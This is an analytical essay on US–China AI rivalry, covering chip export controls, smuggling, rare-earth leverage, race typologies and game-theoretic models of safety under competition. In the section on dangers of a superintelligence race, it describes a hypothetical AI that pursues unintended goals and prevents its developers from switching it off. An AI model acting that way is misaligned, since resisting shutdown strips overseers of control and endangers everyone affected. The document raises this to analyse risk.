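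People who favour *dependence* want the world, including China, to build on American chips. Programmers write AI software for Nvidia's tools, so moving to another company's chips takes time and money. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, was the loudest advocate. He argued that if Nvidia left the Chinese market, Huawei would get the customers and later compete with Nvidia everywhere else. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the idea was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security (2026)).

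Denial works only if a lack of compute is holding Chinese developers back, if smugglers cannot supply the shortfall, and if the United States can use its lead before Chinese factories catch up. It is therefore most attractive to people who expect AI to settle the rivalry within a few years. If the contest lasts for decades, denial looks much worse because it gives China a strong reason to build its own industry. Griffin made the same complaint about the old controls on aerospace.

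Keeping China dependent on American chips works only if Beijing lets its companies remain dependent, which it has shown little sign of doing. American leaders must also accept what China does with the chips. The dependence gives Washington little power unless it is willing to cut the supply, which would drive customers to Huawei. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that H200 sales give China chips it would not otherwise have and so help it build better frontier models.

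The two policies conflict most directly in third countries. Malaysia can hardly become a loyal customer for American chips if each shipment needs Washington's approval, and Huawei is already exploring sales there and in Egypt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), nevertheless commits the government to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". It also states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Days earlier, Bessent had accused Lutnick's department of slowing tougher controls, according to wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips*. Trump defended Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

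### China's chips under the controls

Chinese firms have improved their chips since 2022 but still produce few of them. Feith reports that Nvidia's best AI chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, still lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, Fist's think tank, that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The institute supports export controls, and its figure for the United States presumably counts chips that TSMC makes for American designers.

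Huawei is responding by connecting many weaker chips. It says it will soon be able to link as many as 100,000 in one system, and it has brought the launch of its next chip forward to early 2027. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, but leading Chinese developers still depend largely on Nvidia for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

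Huawei promises to release a new generation of chips about once a year until 2029, each with roughly double the computing power of the last. Worldwide, new AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. If Huawei keeps its promise and the worldwide trend continues, it will have to make about a quarter more chips each year to keep its share of new capacity.

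Memory is the tightest limit. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese firm can yet produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, earned 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 but lacks EUV machines. It is reportedly close to producing one type of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese chip firms have turned to a grey market where high-bandwidth memory costs several times the normal price, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026). Huawei raised the price of its best AI chip by 20 to 50 per cent within two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000).

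These prices weaken the argument that selling Nvidia chips holds Huawei back. A company that is short of memory and can still raise its prices probably already sells everything it makes. Extra H200s would mostly add to China's compute, though they would also reduce the profits that Huawei can spend on better chips. But the controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers by removing Nvidia's best products from a market worth about $50 billion.

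### Compute, smuggling and models

At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Export controls explain only part of the fall, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres. The figure excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI separately estimated at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Adding the median would raise China's share to about 8 per cent, with smuggled chips making up roughly a third of its compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China, including smuggled chips and compute rented from Western cloud companies.

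Smuggling on this scale shows up in trade records. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American prosecutors say smugglers loosened serial-number labels with hair dryers and moved them to dummy servers, so that inspectors would not notice the real ones had gone to China.

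Chinese models have nevertheless stayed within months of the best American ones. That could mean that chips matter less than Sullivan thought, or that Chinese developers have had more good chips than the rules allow. Researchers recently found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Blackwell chips, which China is not allowed to buy, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The developers may have smuggled the chips or rented them abroad. Chinese technology executives have described the chip restrictions as a constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China".

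The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, but by less than China's 5 per cent share of the world's compute would suggest. The November rule may show how much further behind China would be without smuggling and rented chips.

### Rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own, and American pressure has encouraged it to use them. After the December 2024 controls, Beijing quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). It also cut off gallium and germanium exports at the same time, but this was unlikely to do much economic damage.

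Rare earths gave China much more bargaining power. These seventeen metals go into the strong magnets inside electric motors, drones and missiles, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Within weeks carmakers were running short, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago factory for a week. In October Beijing announced that goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of its rare earths. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign chips made with American technology.

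Trump and Xi agreed to a truce on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies. China had therefore used the threat to win a concession on export controls. Trump approved the H200 sales less than six weeks later, although the timing does not prove that the truce led to the approval.

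The United States responded to the shortage much as China had responded to the chip controls. The Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. But new refineries and magnet factories take years to build, and until they open, China can threaten another cut-off. When Washington restricted rented compute in November 2026, China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

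## What kind of race it is, and whether it can be won

Washington restricts chip exports, Beijing restricts rare earth exports, and each spends money to end its dependence on the other. American officials call this rivalry a race, but people use that word for at least four kinds of contest, which differ in what the winner gets and include one that never ends.

### Four contests with one name

In an *arms race*, each side builds weapons because the other does, as Britain and Germany did with dreadnoughts before 1914. The race can end when the sides sign a treaty or go to war, or when one runs out of money. The side in front has better odds in a war while it keeps its lead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) distinguishes contests to build more of a known kind of weapon from contests to develop a new one. It also reports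 mixed evidence on whether arms races lead to war. Early studies found that wars were more common where states had armed rapidly, but a later one found no such link for nuclear build-ups or races between bitter rivals.

A *race to a fixed goal* ends when someone reaches it. President Kennedy announced in 1961 that the United States would land a person on the Moon, and it did in July 1969. The prize was prestige, which a later Soviet landing could not have taken away. The Soviet Union eventually abandoned its own lunar landing programme. But the wider contest in space continued, and the Soviet Union launched the first space station less than two years after the American landing.

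In an *innovation race*, or patent race, firms compete to invent something first. The winner gets a patent, usually for twenty years, and the losers may get nothing for their money. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) notes that in many economic models an early success also helps the rival, who learns from what the inventor discloses. A patent gives its holder a monopoly only because courts enforce it. No court can make a rival great power respect a monopoly, so a state that wants one has to rely on secrecy or export controls.

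*Open-ended economic competition* has no single prize and no end. Japan and Germany have both grown rich by selling cars, and neither had to drive the other out of the market. The leader gets more sales and perhaps more say over technical standards, but it can lose both.

Hypersonic weapons come closest to an arms race, because Russia and the United States each built theirs partly in response to the other. But one glide missile does not stop another, so matching a rival's stock brings less security than matching its battleships once did. Biotechnology is an open-ended economic competition that includes many patent races, one for almost every new drug. Microelectronics is also an economic competition, but since 2022 the United States has also been trying to slow China down, which can improve its relative position without improving its own chips.

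Competition over AI has features of all four kinds of race. Armies adopt AI partly because rival armies do, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has said that in military AI "speed wins". Companies try to be first with each new kind of model, though no patent keeps the others out for long. They also compete for the same customers year after year, as carmakers do. Some people expect the contest to have a fixed goal, superintelligence. The Austrian Institute for International Affairs argues in *The Great AI Game* that states are competing in two contests with different rules and stakes, rather than all following the same path at different speeds.

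### An innovation race between states

Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter call this mixture a *geopolitical innovation race*. They introduced the term in the journal *Geopolitics* in 2025, according to *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from PEASEC, Schmid and Reuter's research group in Darmstadt. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter describe the team's analysis of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'").

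In a pure arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss, each state acts as a single unit, security is the motive and the technology is a weapon. The strategy papers fit this description poorly. They alternated between describing AI as a contest for relative advantage and describing gains for everyone from cooperation and common standards, though the United States put more weight on leadership and the EU on cooperation. They described networks of ministries, firms and universities rather than a single national effort, and listed growth and status as aims alongside security. Chinese documents occasionally mentioned AI weapons such as "killer bees", but most papers presented AI as a key technology for the economy and society.

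Strategy papers show how governments describe the contest, which may differ from how they act. Those cited in the German summary also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT and the chip controls. Schmid and colleagues found that governments treated AI more as a tool of national interest than as a "superintelligence", but the Commerce Department's announcement of its November 2026 rule on rented compute had "American Super Intelligence Technology" in its title. PEASEC adds that opportunities for cross-border cooperation exist but states rarely use them.

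The German team advises governments to stop speaking of an arms race because the phrase oversimplifies and could encourage escalation. Its own label keeps the word "race", although a contest in which both sides can gain and nobody has fixed a goal is closer to ordinary competition. Diehl and Lambach concluded in 2022 that the rivalry over AI was real but not a classic arms race. *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, by Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, does use the term, and examines how states build AI into command systems and military doctrine. The two views are compatible if only the military part of the contest is an arms race.

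### Whether there is a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a military AI race can't be won as the race to the Moon was, because states keep adding capabilities without reaching an endpoint. New weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, so a lead brings only a temporary advantage. By their account, a state could win for good only by conquering its rival, by destroying the rival's ability to do AI research and then watching it indefinitely, or by threatening annihilation so credibly that the rival submitted permanently. Arbel and Tokson argue that officials who mean one of these should say so openly. That is a fair demand, because neither Bessent's "game over" nor the Action Plan's "dominance" specifies what the United States would do to China after winning.

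Their economic argument is less secure. They say customers switch easily between AI models and care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, so several firms can lead in different ways at once. That describes the market of early 2026, and they concede that it is hard to know whether more lasting advantages will emerge. They also name two technologies, EUV lithography and stealth aircraft, that are much harder to copy than AI and in which leads have lasted for decades. On that reasoning, microelectronics allows long leads even though it has no finish line.

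People who believe in a finish line usually place it at superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner took a similar view in 2024. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world", and Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

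Superintelligence would be valuable for what its owner could do with it, whereas reaching the Moon was itself the goal. The case for a lasting lead rests on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that the returns from self-improvement will probably diminish, that the need for chips, factories and electricity will slow the process, and that a rival will soon catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that returns will diminish, and think the early stages of a self-improvement cycle may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

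Arbel and Tokson object that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably safe, and they call the attempt to build one "a race toward a brick wall". They do not deny that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anyone could gain those advantages.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build a healthy lead so that it can "cash in" part of that lead by spending extra months on safety at the most dangerous stage. Washington would then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. China might attack before the United States reached that position. Washington would have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly on superintelligence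 might also help a dictator at home. Finally, the plan needs an American government that cares enough about safety to give up some of its lead.

### Three ways for a race to go wrong

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence, and the simplest is that the United States could lose. At most one side can win, so an American who believes the winner would take everything should find the race frightening as well as urgent.

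The race could also start a war. If it has a finish line, the side that is behind has a reason to stop the other from reaching it, and states have fought preventive wars for similar reasons. Military AI would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and some governments might let it help decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody can count AI capability the way they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Taiwan's chip factories give the United States and China one more reason to fight over the island.

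Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks on a rival's AI programme might fail, and it is hard to imagine either country bombing data centres that belong to a nuclear power. They still think a government might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

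The third danger is that people lose control of the superintelligence, so that neither country wins. A system that pursued goals its developers did not intend would have reason to prevent them from switching it off, since it could not achieve those goals once it was off. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 per cent saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race makes loss of control more likely because safety work takes time and staff, and a developer who skips it may build superintelligence first.

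This third danger also gives rivals a reason to help each other, because no state gains if its opponent loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to AI safety problems in the same way, even if the two countries agree on nothing else.

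### A model with two teams

Bostrom also co-wrote the best-known model of how such a race affects safety. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Two teams are enough to show how the model works.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the higher score wins. The winner then switches on its AI. The AI works with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins both teams. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse a rival's safe win is than its own. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

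Suppose each team knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap, *g*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *g* below the leader's, so it compares two options:

- If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- If it overtakes by the smallest possible margin, its own AI works with a probability of almost *s* − *g*, and that is also its average payoff.

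Overtaking pays if *s* − *g* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *g*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *g*/*e*, the highest level of safety that does not tempt the follower, or 1 if *g*/*e* comes to more than 1. With a gap of 0.2, the results are:

| Cost of coming second (*e*) | Leader's safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster | Leader's average payoff | Follower's average payoff |
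|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |

The leader has the same capability and head start in every row, and it always wins. Its victory is worth a fifth as much in the last row as in the first, because the AI it wins with usually fails.

Race framing affects *e*. A speech can change how bad people expect second place to be, even though it gives neither side more chips or talent. Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled away puts *e* close to 1, while Sullivan's picture of slower growth and weaker deterrence puts it much lower. Some people would put *e* above 1. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Armstrong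 and colleagues exclude values above 1 from their model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which players see second place as infinitely bad and race however large the catastrophe would be.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. If the United States is ahead, how safely it develops AI depends on how much Beijing fears an American victory. In this model, an American promise of global dominance is therefore dangerous more because of its effect in China than on American voters.

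Safety also depends on the ratio of *g* to *e*. A bigger lead allows more caution, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the benefit disappears if the measures that widen the lead make the rival proportionally more afraid of losing. If export controls doubled both the gap, from 0.2 to 0.4, and *e*, from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

### The effect of knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues expected some of their results, such as the danger of greater enmity, but information surprised them. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Suppose that *e* is 1 and that each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 2. Their formulas then give these chances of disaster:

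| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know they are almost equal in capability cut their precautions to get ahead. If a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, it can expect a small cut in safety to improve its odds only slightly, which is not worth the risk against a single opponent. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams are reckless, and they are less likely to win against many others.

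The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that the higher score wins for certain, that everyone chooses once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams, that information could be fuzzy, and that the race could unfold over time. Readers on the forum LessWrong objected in *AI arms race* that precautions might help a team build something that works, and that the model has no regulator. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds and the disaster strikes only a player who skipped the precautions. That last assumption fits a company with a faulty product better than it fits superintelligence. Nobody has measured *e* or *s* for a real government, so the model can show the direction of an effect but not its size.

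Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the 2013 model, which changed its result about information. In their version a higher score only makes victory more likely, by an amount that depends on a number they call *decisiveness*. A team whose score is 0.2 ahead wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if it is 10. At very high values the higher score always wins, as in the 2013 model. They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that when capabilities are public, rivals who learn that they are far apart take fewer risks, while rivals who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so most races are safer if everyone knows who is ahead than if each state knows only its own position.

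The atomic bomb is a historical example of a weapon that was risky to develop. American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They showed this was improbable but stayed uneasy until the first test in 1945. The United States pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the bomb seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for it if he had known the Germans would fail. Biological weapons carry a similar risk during development. An anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed many people in Sverdlovsk.

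How much risk a follower takes depends on how far behind it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that repeatedly choose whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. A weak or only moderately hostile follower does not deploy the technology unless it catches up. A hostile follower that is close behind deploys it before understanding it well, and the shared risk then falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model a wider gap is always at least as safe, but here the danger is greatest when a hostile rival is just behind. Estimates of a lead of a few months put China roughly in that position.

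In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. They were people playing an idealised game, not governments with intelligence agencies and armies, but the result is at least evidence that some real competitors act as the models predict when they are behind.

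### Whether both sides would rather stop

The usual argument for racing treats the contest as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that racing endangers the state that races, that people overestimate its benefits, and that it makes the rival more likely to race. If they are right, each state would serve its own interests better by not racing.

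The heads of two leading AI companies describe something between these positions. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with that exchange and models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that ends all their profits.

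Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 5 per cent if its rival paused. If the month carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever the rival does. If the chance is 8 per cent, it prefers to stop only if the rival does too. The firms then face a coordination problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. If each can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, both stop at or before the point where the risk outweighs the gain. If that information is slow or unreliable, both may continue indefinitely, which would make disaster certain.

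Trust matters as much as transparency in the model. A firm that doubts its rival's rationality may fear that the rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until the disaster happens. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

In a second model by the same economists, firms choose how fast to advance instead of whether to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. The firms race if the danger is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research makes restraint more likely, but firms may still race even when safety research advances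 almost as fast as AI can. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their best systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest. In their 2013 model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In the newer models, each side keeps choosing, and information lets it see whether the other is holding back and respond. Two governments in a decades-long rivalry are more like the sides in the newer models, although a government that expects a single decisive breakthrough may behave as though it will choose only once.

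Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two forces that drive a race, which are the prize for arriving first and the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger its speed creates. He imagines three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, they get through it in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much compute they spend on making AI more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 per cent.

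The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His more useful result is an estimate of how much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule comes from the contest for the prize. If he removes the contest first, over 90 per cent of the gap disappears. If he removes the shared hazard first, the contest accounts for less of it, and the average over both orders is 65 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44 per cent. On these assumptions, the size of the prize matters a great deal, but reducing it would not be enough.

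In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds them all, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. He also finds that the race would slow to the coordinated pace if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, since nobody could then get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

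Fudenberg and Koh think their models might apply to the United States and China as well as to firms. If they do, and the danger is high, Washington's best choice depends on Beijing's. Racing makes sense if China will never stop, but it would be a serious mistake if China would hold back when the United States did.

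## Whether China is running the same race

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and officials have treated the plan as proof that Beijing is racing too. But a state can compete hard in AI without having the same goal as its rival. If the race is to build superintelligence, the claim that China is in it needs evidence that its leaders are trying to build it first.

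### What China's leaders have written

In 2017, Chinese planners aimed to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). They called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted it in military command systems as well as in factories. In October 2018 Xi Jinping went further and ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal paper, recounts. Sullivan later used the same metaphor to describe American policy.

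This wording suggests a government that wants to be first, but its officials have since written mostly about the economy. In August 2025 the State Council issued guidelines for AI Plus, an initiative to build AI into manufacturing, consumer products, public services and scientific research. The guidelines set targets for how widely people and firms use AI, but not for how capable the best model should be. The publication Transformer found no reference in them to AGI or superintelligence. The officials' most urgent concerns were growth and an ageing population, and AI Plus followed the pattern of Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that did much the same with the web.

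The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious verb as a sign that the government has not committed itself to any particular approach. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also less dramatic than the English one, because it can mean an AI with many uses as well as an AI that matches people. The Politburo, the Communist Party's committee of about two dozen senior leaders, had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The subject's move from a meeting summary to the national plan in three years suggests growing interest but hardly a crash programme.

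Neither of Xi's constant themes, "new productive forces" and "self-reliance", requires China to build superintelligence, or to build it before anyone else. He began to speak of new productive forces in September 2023, meaning growth that comes from technology rather than from more workers, buildings and borrowed money. China's property market was collapsing at the time, and he needed another source of growth. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he called for self-reliance, telling officials to build chips and basic software that China controls itself and to direct the whole effort towards practical uses. Both slogans have a competitive side, and American export controls are the main reason self-reliance is urgent.

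Officials who explain the policy to the public compare AI to older general-purpose technologies. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, likened it to the "steam engine, electricity and the internet" in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Ding and Dafoe argue that such technologies strengthen a state over decades, which gives planners a reason to hurry without expecting a single moment of victory.

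### Planning for intelligentised warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe the matter with more urgency. Their doctrine divides modern war into three stages: *mechanised* warfare, which depends on tanks, ships and aircraft; *informatised* warfare, which depends on sensors and networks that connect those weapons; and *intelligentised* warfare, in which AI helps commanders and weapons decide what to do. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as "on the horizon", and in 2020 the Party's leaders told the PLA to develop all three capabilities at once.

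Some Chinese officers have imagined a battlefield "singularity", a point at which machines decide faster than people can follow. This is close to Hegseth's belief that speed wins. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In February 2025 the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models.

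The premise that China is running the same race holds up well in military AI. The PLA and the Pentagon study each other's programmes and cite each other when they ask for money. They are in an ordinary arms race over drones, targeting and command systems, and neither needs superintelligence to take part. One difficulty for the PLA is that the Party demands close political control of its officers, which is awkward to combine with machines that act before an officer can check them.

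### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, has made the fullest case that China is not running the same race. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, his 2026 book chapter, argues that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that rivalry in AI is inevitable for now, but they argue that Chinese leaders are not trying to reach AGI before the United States.

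Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most influential Chinese policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they want it in the American sense. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a Manhattan Project. The state does not seem to be preparing to take over its AI laboratories. In a major 2024 resolution on economic reform, the Party's leaders wrote about removing technological chokepoints and giving private firms more room, and in April 2025 China passed a law to protect private businesses.

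They also point to China's work on safety, which a state in an all-out sprint would have reason to neglect. The same 2024 resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance that July. Chinese firms also keep publishing the weights of their best models, so anyone, including an American competitor, can use and study them.

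Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather its best chips in a few places, which a state would have to do to reach AGI by the American route. The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not an independent check on his argument, but it quotes several other specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Graham Webster of Stanford finds little in Chinese debate that resembles the American story of one laboratory leading humanity into a new era.

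Some Chinese scientists also disagree with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead there. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think an AI must learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, building the largest data centre won't win the race, and the two countries could both want AGI while working on quite different things.

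A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says a race needs two competitors who are trying to win. By that test, the race to AGI is between American companies.

### The founders, the money and the doubts

Several heads of Chinese AI companies want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the leaders of Zhipu AI have described it as their companies' goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the final goal. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), a notice from a Georgetown University research centre, reports that Alibaba's position challenged the common view that China cares only about practical applications.

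Chinese AI companies lack the budgets to match their ambitions. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison overstates the gap, since Zhipu is a small company. Alibaba, which is closer in scale to the American giants, promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing over three years. But the American giants spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and no Chinese company comes near that.

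The state has also put money into AI. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $137 billion) over five years to companies in the AI supply chain, two days after OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre project in the United States. That month, investors including China's national chip fund also set up a 60 billion yuan AI fund. Firms must repay most of the bank's money, which covers everything from chips to robots. The bank's promise is good evidence that Beijing wants a strong AI industry, but much weaker evidence that it is funding a race to superintelligence.

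According to *China's Advanced AI Research*, a report from Georgetown's CSET, researchers in China work on general AI and know that it could matter in war. The report treats AGI from this work as possible but not especially likely, and warns that advances might take forms that outsiders do not recognise as intelligence. This is a difficulty for Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, because an observer who watches for giant data centres could miss a different Chinese route to AGI.

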